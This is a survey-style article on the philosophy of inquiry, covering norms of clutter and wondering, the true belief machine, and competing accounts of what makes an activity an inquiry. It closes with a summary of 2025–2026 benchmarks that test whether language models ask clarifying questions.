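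One objection is that burning the patch would prevent the biologist from learning how it would have developed. Carr answers by supposing that the patch is so complex, and will outlive the biologist by so long, that she would learn little about its development by watching. Another objection is that watching might reveal general laws of biology, but we can suppose there are many similar patches that would reveal the same laws.

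Readers may also be reluctant to destroy living things, so Carr gives examples where nothing dies. Someone wants to know the chance that a ball drawn from an urn of white and blue balls will be blue. She can watch a series of draws, or pour in blue dye and be certain that the chance is 1. Someone else wants to know where a flock of birds will be next January. He can study their movements, or build a sanctuary so comfortable that they are sure to be in it.

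Carr says one can end up with true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them. Inquiry aims only at discovering them. Squared error can't distinguish the two, because it measures only the gap between a credence and the facts, which one can close by changing either.

A critic could say that burning the patch isn't an act of inquiry. Carr doubts that acts of inquiry form a separate class, since inquiring involves gathering evidence and people gather some in almost everything they do. When she ate tacos, for example, she got evidence that the salsa hadn't gone off. She adds that the critic would still have to explain why burning things to make them predictable isn't part of inquiry.

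Carr then considers a more limited role for accuracy, without accepting or rejecting it. On this proposal, an inquirer's accuracy about a claim matters to inquiry only if none of her available actions would affect the claim's chance of being true. The biologist can affect how many species the patch will contain, so being right about that number has no value in itself. But she can't affect what would happen if she left the patch alone, and burning it would make that harder to learn. The proposal also explains why introducing a new species to the patch could be good inquiry, since she would learn how it interacts with the existing ones.

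The proposal surprisingly implies that, in many ordinary cases, learning the answer to one's own question would have no value for inquiry, although learning related facts would. It also can't be extended to the norms of belief. Suppose Nora is deciding how to spend the evening. It would be irrational for her to be more confident that she will go to the gym than that she will go to the gym or the cinema. Both claims are under her control, so if accuracy about such claims didn't matter, accuracy couldn't explain why her credences are irrational. Carr concludes that, if the proposal is right about inquiry, accuracy matters differently in the norms of inquiry and the norms of belief.

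A defender of accuracy could reply that the man watching the birds really wants to know where they would go if left alone, which he can't learn from the sanctuary. Carr thinks the limited proposal has the advantage of not depending on a decision about what someone's real question is. The reply still seems right about the birds. But if it is, the man's question rules out the sanctuary, and accuracy measures only how well he answers that question.

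Her cases also show a risk in trying to turn the being from the earlier sections into an inquirer by giving it the goal of being accurate. The being would then have a reason to look for evidence, but an equally good reason to make the world simpler.

### Trivial truths

People don't want to believe every truth. In 1986 Gilbert Harman proposed that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. He used this rule to argue against the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from what they believe. If Nora believes that her keys are on the counter, it follows that they are on the counter or seven is an even number, and endless other claims follow in the same way. Her mind has limited room, and she has better uses for it.

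Friedman developed this rule in 2018 and drew a much larger conclusion from it. She calls a subject "junk" for a person at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of the person's interests, and her version of the rule forbids believing junk. If the rule is right, she writes, "evidence alone doesn't demand belief", and it can't permit belief by itself either. Whether a person may believe something would also depend on the person's interests. One could keep some norms based only on evidence, but the rule against junk would regularly override them.

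Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (*In Defense of Clutter*, *Ergo*, 2022) reply with the following case. You have very good evidence that it will rain and that your neighbour takes an umbrella to work when it rains. You have no interest in whether she will take one today, but the question crosses your mind and the answer is obvious. Surely you may believe that she will, although Friedman's rule forbids it.

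A defender of the rule might say that you became interested in the umbrella by asking about it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues don't insist that this is wrong. But if asking a question is enough to make you interested in it, then your practical interests no longer limit what you may believe, and Friedman's larger conclusion doesn't follow. Reading the rule as a wide-scope norm doesn't help much. You could then obey it by changing your interests until you cared about the umbrella, which is a strange thing to require of someone who has just drawn an obvious conclusion.

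They also distinguish this case from Friedman's example of counting windows. In her example the inquiry was urgent and stray thoughts would spoil it, but in this case you may not be inquiring into anything, and forming the belief takes almost no effort. They suggest that a rule against clutter, if there is one, applies to asking and considering questions. You might deserve criticism for letting your mind wander to umbrellas, but not for the conclusion you then reach about them.

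The umbrella case is a good reason to reject Friedman's claim that evidence can't permit a belief on its own. It doesn't undermine her claim that evidence doesn't demand belief, at least where nobody has asked the question. If you had never thought about your neighbour's umbrella, you would have had the same evidence and no belief, and you wouldn't have been at fault. Harman's reason for the rule also applies only to limited minds, which have to leave most questions unasked. A being with unlimited room could believe all the trivialities without crowding anything out.

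### Norms that require wondering

People cannot investigate even all the questions they ask. In "Zetetic Epistemology", Friedman counts a question as part of someone's research agenda if she is even mildly curious about it, so a typical agenda ranges from life's great mysteries to where a bill has gone. Friedman suggests that which questions a person works on should depend on many things, including how curious the person is, how much she needs the answer, how valuable it would be, how likely she is to get it and how hard she would have to work.

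The person must then choose a method. Someone in the living room who wants to know whether the stove is off can walk to the kitchen and look. She could also drive to the office, phone a neighbour who has a key, and have him look at the stove and post her the answer, or she could try to build a device that sees through the kitchen wall. If they worked, all three methods would give her the same accurate belief, but only the first is sensible.

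These norms cover how to choose among questions a person already has, but not whether anyone ever ought to wonder about something new. In *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, Whitcomb and Millson observe that nearly all the norms in this literature forbid wondering, and they call these "norms of restriction". An example is Friedman's rule against wondering whether it is raining while believing that it is raining. Under a "norm of expansion", it is irrational not to wonder about something in certain conditions.

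To show that there are such norms, they describe a man who wonders who wrote the *Republic*. He knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but he insists that he doesn't wonder who wrote the *Meno*. This is irrational, and no norm of pure restriction can explain why, since he could stop being irrational by wondering about more. They propose that it is irrational to wonder about one question but not a second when, given what one knows, the second "resolves" the first. Roughly, this means that any answer to the second question would provide an answer to the first, that the second has a true answer if the first does, and that one's knowledge doesn't already settle them. They take this relation from erotetic logic, the logic of questions.

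The man can also satisfy this norm if he stops wondering who wrote the *Republic*. Friedman suggests a similar constraint on research agendas. If you are wondering whether Joe or Ali went to the party, you should presumably also be wondering whether Joe went or whether Ali did. Both norms apply only to someone who is already wondering about something, so a being that never wonders can't break either.

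The norms of belief provide a close parallel. Achilles knows that Plato wrote the *Republic* and that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but he refuses to believe that Plato wrote the *Meno*. He ought to believe this, much as the other man ought to have one more question. But the norm about questions doesn't follow from the norm about beliefs, because Achilles could accept every consequence of what he knows without wondering about anything.

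A norm of expansion that applied to everyone would have to go directly from what people know to what they should ask. Erotetic logic offers a candidate link, on which knowledge raises a question if it guarantees that the question has an answer without providing one. Knowing that someone stole the tarts, for example, raises the question of who did. But a person's knowledge also raises nearly every yes-or-no question that it leaves unsettled, since either yes or no must be true. If people had to wonder about all these questions, they would have to wonder whether the number of blades of grass on each lawn is even, which is the kind of clutter that Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think a norm might forbid.

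Friedman's view that suspending judgment is part of inquiring might offer another way to derive requirements to inquire from the norms of belief. If suspending judgment on a question means having it open, then a norm requiring people to suspend judgment on every question their evidence doesn't settle would also require them to open all those questions. But most people neither believe an answer nor suspend judgment about most questions, which is hardly a fault. A more plausible norm would require only those who are considering a question to suspend judgment about it. Friedman herself uses the connection to restrict inquiry rather than require it, concluding that if a person shouldn't suspend judgment about a question, it shouldn't be on her agenda.

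So the usual norms of belief don't seem to require anyone to wonder unless we add a premise about what is worth knowing or what someone wants to know.

### The true belief machine

Paulson (2023), in *Epistemic Normativity & Epistemic Autonomy*, tests the idea that it doesn't matter if a believer has no questions, as long as it has the answers. The test is a variation on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged into it a life of pleasant illusions. Paulson's "true belief machine" is a brain chip that receives updates from a distant supercomputer and gives its user true beliefs on a great many subjects. The user moves around and acts like anyone else, but no longer inquires, draws inferences or reflects on what she believes.

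Paulson argues against the view, which he attributes to Alvin Goldman among others, that only true belief has epistemic value in its own right, and that inquiry and reflection have value only because they lead to it. This view implies that the user is no worse off epistemically than someone who worked out the same beliefs for herself, and better off than an ordinary inquirer who has fewer. Paulson finds both claims hard to believe, but his argument depends only on rejecting the first.

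Defenders might say that the user has no beliefs, because a belief is partly a state from which one can draw inferences. Paulson replies that she may still be able to draw inferences but never need to, just as someone whose friends always bring her water never has to get it herself. And if she has equally accurate states that guide her actions but aren't beliefs, the defenders have to explain why beliefs would be better. They can't say that inferences lead to more truths, since the machine provides more truths than inference does.

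Another defence is that her beliefs lack justification, because they come from the chip and not from reasons. Paulson accepts that they may lack it, but argues that if truth is all that matters, justification is only a means to truth. He borrows Linda Zagzebski's comparison to a good cup of espresso, which is no worse for having come from an unreliable machine.

Paulson thinks the user's real loss is her autonomy. He draws on Adam Carter's work on cognitive enhancement to explain how the machine differs from more modest technology. A person who knows she has a reliable thermometer in her head can understand where her beliefs about the temperature come from and fit them in with the rest of her thinking. The user of the true belief machine has no active thinking left to fit her beliefs into. Someone who values only true belief can't count this as a loss, since they would value autonomy only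 for the truths it led to.

The best defence of the opposing view is that the user has lost something, but nothing epistemic. Someone who likes crosswords would rather solve one than read the solution, and nobody thinks that working out the answers makes them better. Inquiring may be valuable in the same way, as part of a good life. Paulson replies that epistemology is about success and failure in thinking, and that the user hardly thinks. He objects that if his opponents define "epistemic" so that only truth counts, they win by stipulation. This objection is fair, but they could instead argue that the crossword comparison explains our reluctance to plug in. Paulson's case doesn't rule this out, so it is better evidence that inquiring has value than that its value is epistemic.

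Near the end, Paulson also discusses a practical limitation of the machine. Unless it makes its user omniscient, she may some day want to know whether chocolate is toxic to cats, find that it has uploaded nothing about this, and be unable to look it up as an ordinary person would. Those who value only true belief can say that everything else she has learned makes up for this. Paulson adds that one could design the machine to follow her interests, as a phone offers a traffic report before its owner leaves the house. That would probably get her the answer about chocolate, but only if she still had interests. With a user who had never wanted to know anything, the machine would have no interests to follow when choosing between facts about chocolate and facts about blades of grass.

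## What makes an activity an inquiry, 2015–2025

People could have other reasons for nearly anything they do to find something out. Jane Friedman (2024) gives everyday examples in *inquiry in epistemology*. Someone might look at pictures of snakes to identify the one she just saw, or because she likes snakes. She might sip a smoothie to check the taste, or because she is thirsty. An observer couldn't tell which, so whether the sip is an inquiry must depend on her state of mind or the purpose of the activity. Philosophers, including both Jane Friedman and Daniel Friedman of Stanford University, disagree about which state of mind or purpose makes an activity an inquiry.

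### Having a question open

Jane Friedman argued in 2015 that a person is inquiring into a question for exactly as long as she has an interrogative attitude to it, such as curiosity or wondering. The person doesn't have to do anything else, mentally or physically. This view allows for pauses in long inquiries. A physicist working on the mass of a particle is still inquiring when she goes to lunch and talks about football, because the question is still open for her.

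Pautz objects that the condition is too easy to meet. In his example, his mind wanders during a department meeting, and he is curious for three seconds about how much physical space the internet takes up before he goes back to listening. On Friedman's account he was inquiring for those three seconds, which seems wrong. If he looked up the answer later that day, he would be inquiring then. Pautz suggests that inquiring takes a fair amount of activity, such as asking questions or weighing arguments. He also notes that Friedman sometimes writes about having a question on one's research agenda, which may need less activity than inquiring into it.

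Jane Friedman's draft *The Examined Life* (2026) has since described someone who is often curious but never inquires. Chip has a brain implant that detects when he becomes curious and a moment later makes him know the answer. It never makes a mistake, and Chip knows this. When he wakes up in a hotel and wonders where he is, he knows before he can look around. He never searches his memory, reads a street sign to find his way or asks a friend how she has been. Unlike the user of Paulson's true belief machine, who stopped inquiring altogether, Chip has questions all day long. If he isn't inquiring, then being curious can't be enough to make someone an inquirer.

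A defender of the 2015 account could say that Chip inquires very briefly, until each answer arrives. That is no easier to believe than Pautz's three-second inquiry, and Friedman doesn't say it. She now holds that all inquiring involves asking questions, which Chip doesn't do even in her broad sense of "asking". In that sense, one can ask another person, ask oneself, as when searching one's memory or thinking through a puzzle, or put a question to the world, for example by touching the clothes in the dryer to find out whether they are dry.

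His friend Bud has the same technology in a wearable device. Bud has to say each question aloud and listen to the answer, and he never tries to find anything out any other way. Friedman counts him as an inquirer, but only barely. He doesn't reason anything out or examine the things he is curious about, and she thinks his life is hardly better than Chip's. Her verdict seems right, but it shows that the condition about asking is very easy to satisfy.

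Friedman also imagines a man called X, who has lost all interest in learning anything because of a drug. He still has beliefs and desires, and he can walk to the shop for juice if he already knows the way. But he won't look for cars before he crosses the road or check why his flat smells of smoke, so Friedman expects him to die soon and to learn very little before then. People notice many things because they are looking for something, such as a particular chocolate bar on a crowded shelf, whereas X notices mostly loud noises and bright flashes.

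X is a useful comparison for a being whose credences always fit its evidence but which has no curiosity, and so never looks for better evidence. X suggests that such a being would know very little about its surroundings unless someone else gave it information.

### An aim that belongs to the activity

Two people moving pieces around a board are playing chess only if the aim of their game is checkmate. Philosophers call this kind of aim "constitutive", because an activity without it would be a different activity. In 2021 Christoph Kelp argued that the constitutive aim of inquiry is to settle a question. He and some others think that settling a question requires knowledge.

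*Inquiry, Questions, and Actions* (Guilielmo 2024) discusses one of Kelp's own examples, which shows the appeal of the view that inquiry aims at knowledge. Nora is worried that she left the gas on, so she pays a brainwashing service to make her believe that she turned it off. She gets the belief, and it may even be true, but she hasn't inquired into whether the gas is off. The view can explain why, since she wasn't trying to gain knowledge. Kelp notes that evidentialists could instead explain the case by saying that inquiring essentially involves gathering evidence.

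Guilielmo doubts that aiming at an answer is enough for inquiry. A quiz contestant who has no idea what the capital of Honduras is may guess. She is trying to answer a question, but she isn't inquiring into it. This is a good objection to the version of the view that Guilielmo attributes to Nicholas Smith, on which inquiry is just answering questions. Kelp can reply that the contestant is only trying to say the right name, since she can't expect to come to know the capital by guessing.

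Kelp counts automatic beliefs as results of inquiry, so on his view a person who recognises a melody the moment she hears it has inquired. Guilielmo replies that the listener wasn't trying to settle anything, so by Kelp's own condition she wasn't inquiring. Kelp answers with a "lightweight" view on which inquiry belongs to a broader class of activities of finding things out. But Guilielmo points out that "find out", like "notice" or "win", describes how something ends, and a person can find something out without having done anything to bring that about.

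When a loud bang wakes a sleeper, Kelp could say that knowledge is the aim of her hearing and not of the sleeper herself, much as pumping blood is the aim of a heart that wants nothing. That would make his view consistent. It would also give the being with accurate credences its best chance of counting as an inquirer, since its way of forming credences might aim at knowledge even if the being itself had no aim. The drawback is that we would have to say the sleeper inquired into whether there was a noise.

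### A process that questions start and guide

Guilielmo thinks that attitude-based and aim-based accounts each describe one part of inquiry. On his view, inquiry is a process in which questioning attitudes guide actions towards an epistemic goal, such as knowledge or understanding. These attitudes start the process and guide what the person does until it ends. He compares them to intentions, which also guide an action while it is going on. If the questioning attitude disappears halfway through, the person is no longer inquiring, even if she continues the same actions, such as opening drawers.

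The actions are of two broad kinds, gathering evidence and evaluating it. Many are mental, such as trying to remember something or imagining alternatives. Two historians could do entirely different things and still both be inquiring into what part Sylvia Ageloff played in Trotsky's assassination, as long as the same question guided them.

Guilielmo's clearest example is a game of hide-and-seek. You wonder where your little brother is hiding and picture the places he might have chosen. You rule out your parents' bedroom and then the kitchen, and finally find him in a closet. The game is mostly for fun, but it meets all his requirements for inquiry. By contrast, someone who wonders how decaffeinated coffee is made but never does anything about it isn't inquiring, because her question doesn't guide any action. The requirement that a question guide action also deals well with Pautz's meeting.

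The most difficult cases for Guilielmo are those in which people check things they already know, apparently without wondering about them. When someone double-checks that she bought her tickets, he says that she is really asking whether she knows that she bought them, and that she wants reassurance. Woodard objected to a similar reply that it confuses why someone checks with what they check, and the objection works just as well here.

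His other reply concerns Falbo's case of two operators who independently check your harness before a bungee jump, though they already know it is secure and needn't be curious about it. Guilielmo says they are following a code of conduct, not inquiring. That would be true of an operator who tugged each strap without paying attention. But the code presumably exists to make someone find out whether the harness is secure, and a conscientious operator who felt a loose buckle would stop the jump. It is odd to deny that she was inquiring just because the code required her to check.

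Guilielmo could accommodate her, because he counts considering a question and deliberating about it, as well as wondering, as questioning attitudes. But as this list grows, it becomes more important to explain what the attitudes on it have in common. Gaultier (2024), in *What is it to have an inquisitive attitude?*, assumes that all inquirers share a single attitude to their question and tries to identify it. He considers doubt, curiosity, the desire to know and wondering, asking of each whether everyone in an inquisitive state of mind has it and whether having it is enough to put someone in that state.

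In Gaultier's view, the first three fail and wondering is more complicated. Examples from earlier sections support part of this view. Masny's depressed detective investigates a bicycle theft without being curious about it. People also doubt things without caring whether they are true, as someone might doubt a salesman's story and walk on.

Wondering may do better because a person can apparently wonder without wanting anything. In *Wondering on and with Purpose*, Drucker holds that to wonder is to consider various possible answers to a question. The end of reaching a better attitude to some of those answers gives the activity its structure, but the wonderer needn't desire that end. The detective could then wonder who took the bicycle while wishing he were at home. If Drucker is right, a lack of desires doesn't by itself prevent a being from wondering. The being would still have to consider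 possible answers to reach a better view of them, and updating its credences whenever evidence arrives doesn't obviously amount to that.

### Intending to answer a question

Daniel Friedman, in *Intentions and Inquiry*, argues that the central attitude in inquiry is an intention. He relies on Michael Bratman's theory that intending to do something means having at least a partial plan for doing it. Plans, unlike wishes, put rational pressure on a person. If Nora intends to go to the supermarket this afternoon, she should work out how to get there, avoid plans that would prevent it, and not keep changing her mind. She needn't do any of this if she only wishes she were there.

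A question-directed intention is an intention to answer a question by forming a "settled attitude" to one of its complete answers. A person has a settled attitude to an answer when she has made up her mind and will rely on that answer in her later thinking and actions. Settled attitudes include belief, knowledge, understanding and certainty, but not a hunch or a middling credence. The intention specifies which settled attitude the person aims to form, although she may have only a vague or unspoken idea of it. For instance, Nora might intend to answer the question "Where are my keys?" by coming to know where they are.

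On this account, a person is inquiring into a question if she has acted on such an intention and it still guides her. She may also be curious, but her curiosity isn't what makes her an inquirer. Daniel Friedman supports this with two cases. In the first, a disenchanted scientist neither wonders nor cares about her assigned question, but she designs and runs experiments to answer it. She is inquiring, so curiosity isn't necessary. In the second, someone daydreams about the charges of subatomic particles but has no plans to learn anything about them. If he is an inquirer at all, he is a very different kind from the physicist who studies them, so curiosity isn't sufficient for the kind of inquiry that matters.

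The difference between inquiring and daydreaming matters in practice because people need to know who is seriously working on a question so that they can help her, defer to her or fund her. Giving the daydreamer an equal share would be wasteful. Counting the daydreamer as an inquirer also creates a problem for Jane Friedman's instrumental principle that anyone who wants to figure something out ought to take the necessary steps. If idle curiosity made people inquirers and the principle applied to every inquirer, we would all be irrational dozens of times a day just for letting our minds wander.

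Jane Friedman has suggested that interrogative attitudes can be very brief, so the daydreamer might be a genuine inquirer for a moment. Daniel Friedman replies that inquiry would then no longer involve any commitment to finding the answer. He doesn't mind if others use "inquiry" more broadly, as long as they accept that his account identifies the serious inquirers. That concession makes his account easier to defend, but it also means the daydreamer example doesn't refute anyone who uses the word more broadly.

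The account also gives inquiry a fairly definite beginning. Suppose Nora notices at eight that her keys are missing and wonders where they are. At five past she decides to look for them after her coffee, and at ten past she opens the drawer. She has been inquiring since eight on Jane Friedman's 2015 account, but only since ten past on Daniel Friedman's. From five past she has a plan that already affects her thinking, since she would turn down an invitation that left her no time to look, but she doesn't act on it until ten past. Once she has started, she is still inquiring while she makes tea if she means to try the backpack afterwards. If she decides to borrow her flatmate's keys and gives up the search, her inquiry ends, even if she stays curious.

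On this account, Inspector Morse isn't inquiring when he investigates a murder he committed himself, because he intends only to look as though he is. Daniel Friedman adds that if the search turned up conclusive evidence against Morse, a genuine inquirer would keep collecting it, but the guilty Morse would hide it. This test doesn't work for every pretender. Jane Friedman's corrupt Morse, who has learned the killer's name from gangsters, would be happy to see the case solved and might collect the evidence too. One can still say that he doesn't intend to find out who did it, since he thinks he already knows, but his behaviour may not show this.

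### Rebuilding the ignorance norm

The ignorance norm forbids people to inquire into what they already know. Daniel Friedman derives a version of it from a general limit on intentions, in three steps:

1. It is irrational to intend to bring something about while taking it to be already done.
2. An inquirer intends to reach a particular settled attitude to an answer, such as knowledge.
3. Someone who has reached that attitude has done what she intended to do, so it is irrational for her to go on intending it.

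Someone who knows the answer to a question can't sensibly intend to come to know it, just as a woman who has just been sworn in as president can't sensibly intend to become president. She can intend to become president again, but that is a different plan.

The resulting norm varies between inquirers because it depends on each one's aim. The surgeon who double-checks which kidney to remove, for example, already knows the answer. Other defenders of the ignorance norm say that she must be asking a new question, but Daniel Friedman can say that her question is the same. She first intended to gain knowledge, and now she intends to become certain. This is simpler than inventing a new question for her, and it explains why people naturally say they are double-checking "just to be sure."

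But the norm is about what a person has done, while the first step of the argument is only about what she takes herself to have done. Kinga wonders whether her door is locked because she doesn't realise that she knows it is. If she intends to come to know whether it is locked, she breaks the norm. But the general limit on intentions doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't take herself to know already. Daniel Friedman replies that something has gone wrong with her access to her own knowledge, for which we may or may not excuse her. That is reasonable, but the fault is then in her self-knowledge, not her plan. His argument supports only the narrower rule that one shouldn't inquire into what one takes oneself to know, which is close to the version that Pautz found safest.

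The flexibility that helps with the surgeon also weakens the norm. Daniel Friedman says it is irrational to check the same thing again with the same intention, because it wastes time and effort. But someone who keeps going back to check the stove may want to be a little more certain each time, so she has a new intention for every trip and never breaks the norm. To criticise her, we would have to say that the extra certainty isn't worth having.

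Daniel Friedman derives the instrumental principle in a similar way. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that a certain step is necessary and that one will take it only if one intends to, and still not intend to take it. An inquirer intends to answer her question and can hardly expect to answer it without investigating in some way, so she ought to investigate. Because the general rule is about planning, he agrees with Falbo that the norm is practical. The norm also no longer applies to people who would merely like to know something, such as the daydreamers.

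### A bored technician and an idle bystander

A technician measuring the acidity of forty water samples may be bored and not care about the results, but still intend to find out which samples are over the legal limit because her employer told her to. Her colleague may have identical samples but intend only to load the machine, press the button and send the file to a chemist. On Daniel Friedman's account, the technician is inquiring into which samples are over the limit and her colleague isn't, although they make the same movements. If the machine gave an impossible reading, she would run the sample again, whereas he would send the file anyway.

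This seems right, and it is the account's best result, but it is less clear that it refutes Jane Friedman. Her *The Examined Life* uses "curiosity" for the state a person is in whenever a question arises for her, even if she wants the answer only for some other task. In that broad sense the technician is curious about her samples. Daniel Friedman stipulates that his scientist has no interrogative attitude, but one may doubt that anyone could plan to answer a question that wasn't open for her in any sense. The technician's case does show that an inquirer needn't find her question interesting. Whether it also shows that an inquirer can have an intention without any other attitude to the question depends on how broadly we define "attitude".

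A bystander sees a fire engine outside a bank, wonders what has happened and walks on. Daniel Friedman, Guilielmo and Pautz would all say she isn't inquiring, and only the 2015 account says she is. But suppose she slows down and cranes her neck to see whether there is smoke. Now she has acted on her curiosity, which should be enough for Guilielmo, and Jane Friedman would say she has put a question to the world. It is less obvious that she has formed a plan to reach a settled attitude. Daniel Friedman could reply that she has an intention she is barely aware of, since he identifies intentions by what they do, not by whether people are conscious of them.

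He would need the same reply for animals. A fox that circles and sniffs an unfamiliar object seems to be finding out what the object is. If that takes an intention to come to know something, the fox apparently has to represent its own knowledge. Haziza answers the same problem about curiosity by saying that it is enough to detect one's ignorance and act to end it. That answer would let the fox have intentions, but they would be much less like plans.

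A being with accurate credences might detect that its credence in an answer was low, but having accurate credences would not by itself make it arrange its other activities to raise that credence.

### Whether believing is already part of inquiring

All these accounts seem to allow that someone could have beliefs without taking part in inquiry. In *Inquiry in Epistemology*, Jane Friedman argues that believing something, or suspending judgment about it, is partly a matter of taking up a position in inquiry. She calls this the entanglement thesis, and it casts doubt on the idea that someone could have beliefs and stay out of inquiry. On her view, a person who suspends judgment about a question treats it as open, and she treats it as closed once she believes an answer.

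Her argument starts from her earlier claim that wondering conflicts with believing because wondering includes suspending judgment. She now describes believing as a commitment to one answer, which conflicts with the commitment to neutrality among all the answers that suspending judgment involves.

She uses the same conflict to work out which other attitudes close a question. Hoping that your favourite player will win doesn't close the question of who will win, because you can hope for it while suspending judgment on that question. High confidence doesn't close a question either, as in her earlier coin example.

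Friedman opposes "doxasticism", her name for the view that epistemic norms apply only to beliefs and similar attitudes. She argues that if epistemologists already assess two moves in inquiry, they need a reason to ignore the rest, such as turning round to see what made a noise. She admits that this doesn't prove that epistemic norms apply more widely, but she intends it to make the traditional boundary look arbitrary.

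The argument depends on a conflict between believing and inquiring, but the cases of Jana and Johnny suggest that people can do both without being confused. Even if the conflict is real, it shows only that belief gets in the way of inquiry, not that belief is part of it. Knowing that a shop is closed gets in the way of planning to buy milk there, but the knowledge isn't part of the planning.

Friedman could answer that treating a question as closed means being disposed to respond in a certain way if it comes up. Giada, who happened to see a bird fly past, would answer the question without going to look. This does connect belief to inquiry, but it doesn't mean that every believer has inquired, and Friedman says a person may believe something without ever having actively looked into it. If a being could never take up a question, we would learn very little about it by calling its beliefs "closed".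 And if it had only credences, no question would be closed for it by Friedman's criterion, and nothing she says about credences implies that any would be open.

The entanglement thesis therefore allows for a believer that never inquires, although it makes belief harder to describe without mentioning questions. The table lists what each account requires for inquiry itself.

| Account | State of mind required | Activity required | Hardest case |
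|---|---|---|---|
| Having the question open | Curiosity, wondering or another interrogative attitude | None | Three seconds of curiosity in a meeting |
| Asking the question | The question has arisen for the inquirer | Putting it to someone or something, including oneself | Bud, who only ever asks his device |
| Constitutive aim | None beyond the aim of settling the question, which takes knowledge | Finding out the answer or trying to, perhaps automatically | Recognising a melody without trying |
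| Guided process | A questioning attitude that starts and guides the activity | Gathering or evaluating evidence | A safety check by someone who already knows |
| Shared attitude | One attitude common to all inquirers, which isn't doubt, curiosity or a desire to know | Not specified | Wondering, which may or may not be that attitude |
| Question-directed intention | An intention to answer the question by reaching a settled attitude | At least one step taken because of the intention | A passer-by who slows down to look |

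## Tests of whether AI systems ask good questions and withhold answers, 2025–2026

Someone watching the bored technician and her colleague might not be able to tell which one is inquiring, and AI systems raise the same difficulty. Researchers can measure the narrower matter of whether a system that answers well also asks good questions, and whether it withholds an answer when it has no good one. Since 2025 they have tested this on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to predict text, then train them further to give responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

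### Choosing the missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, made thousands of problems that can't be solved without asking a question, by removing one necessary fact from solvable ones. In a problem of this kind, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model is asked how many she has now. The right response is to ask how many she started with. They gave each model a list of possible questions, usually with the option that no question was needed, and scored whether it picked one that would settle the problem.

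They treat a problem as a set of variables (here the eggs at the start, the eggs eaten and the eggs left) and rules that connect them. The problem is "underspecified" if the known values and the rules don't determine the value one wants to find. A correct question is one whose answer, whatever it is, would determine that value. This resembles the relation that Whitcomb and Millson borrow from erotetic logic, in which any answer to one question provides an answer to another.

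Li and colleagues ran the models between June 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview picked a correct question for 91% of the school arithmetic problems, but for only 50% of 1,150 logic puzzles and 42% of 7,500 puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4o picked a correct question for 27% of the logic puzzles and 24% of the block puzzles.

To find out whether asking is harder than solving, researchers restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this filter on all 1,150 logic puzzles, but it had picked a correct question for only 37% of them. Lucky guesses may account for part of the gap, because each puzzle has a true-or-false answer and a model had to get only one version of it right. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the test, passed on 1,101 puzzles.

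Li and colleagues also let models answer "not sure". About 42% of the block puzzles in this test lacked a necessary fact, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each chose "not sure" less than 5% of the time. Models that were better at detecting that a fact was missing were only slightly better at identifying it.

An ordinary search program that followed the rules for up to ten steps picked a correct question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the block puzzles. A high score on this test therefore can't show that a language model is curious, since nobody would call the search program curious.

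### Knowing when to stop asking

QuestBench problems need at most one question each. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems that need several. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, the animal is the shark. If the answer is no, the model has to ask more questions, perhaps about feathers and then about eggs, and recognise when it has enough information.

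Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They scored separately whether a model had collected enough facts to determine the answer and whether it then answered correctly. A correct answer alone is poor evidence that a model asked good questions. On an earlier medical test, one model answered 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything. Huang and colleagues prevented this kind of guessing by using groups of problems that start from the same information but have different answers.

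In results from August 2026, models often stopped asking questions too early. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The same models solved the problems when given all the missing facts. This is better evidence of a gap between solving problems and asking for missing facts than QuestBench's filter provides, because here a model couldn't pass by getting only one version of a problem right. Having the questions already asked and answered didn't guarantee success either, since models given the same completed exchange still differed in whether they reached the right conclusion.

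### Asking without a prompt to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with incomplete instructions. Each task has three to five deliberate gaps, which can be missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions, and the model may discover them only partway through. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The model can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a fact only if the question is about one of the gaps.

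The table gives their results from April 2026. A task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, model must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

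These falls exaggerate how badly the models ask questions, because a model must close every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, it would close all four in only 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39%. GPT-5.4 closed only 23% of the gaps. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly half the questions were about things that weren't gaps.

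Models also differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) describes 100 sessions of simulated office work per model, all with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Models ask even fewer questions in response to everyday requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked important information. Seven models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better.

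They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to ask questions. For each request, they prepared several possible questions and scored each on how many missing facts it would draw out and how good the eventual answer could be. Training made the model more likely to ask questions that scored well on both. Afterwards, it drew out missing information for over 88% of vague requests, without asking needless questions when a request was complete.

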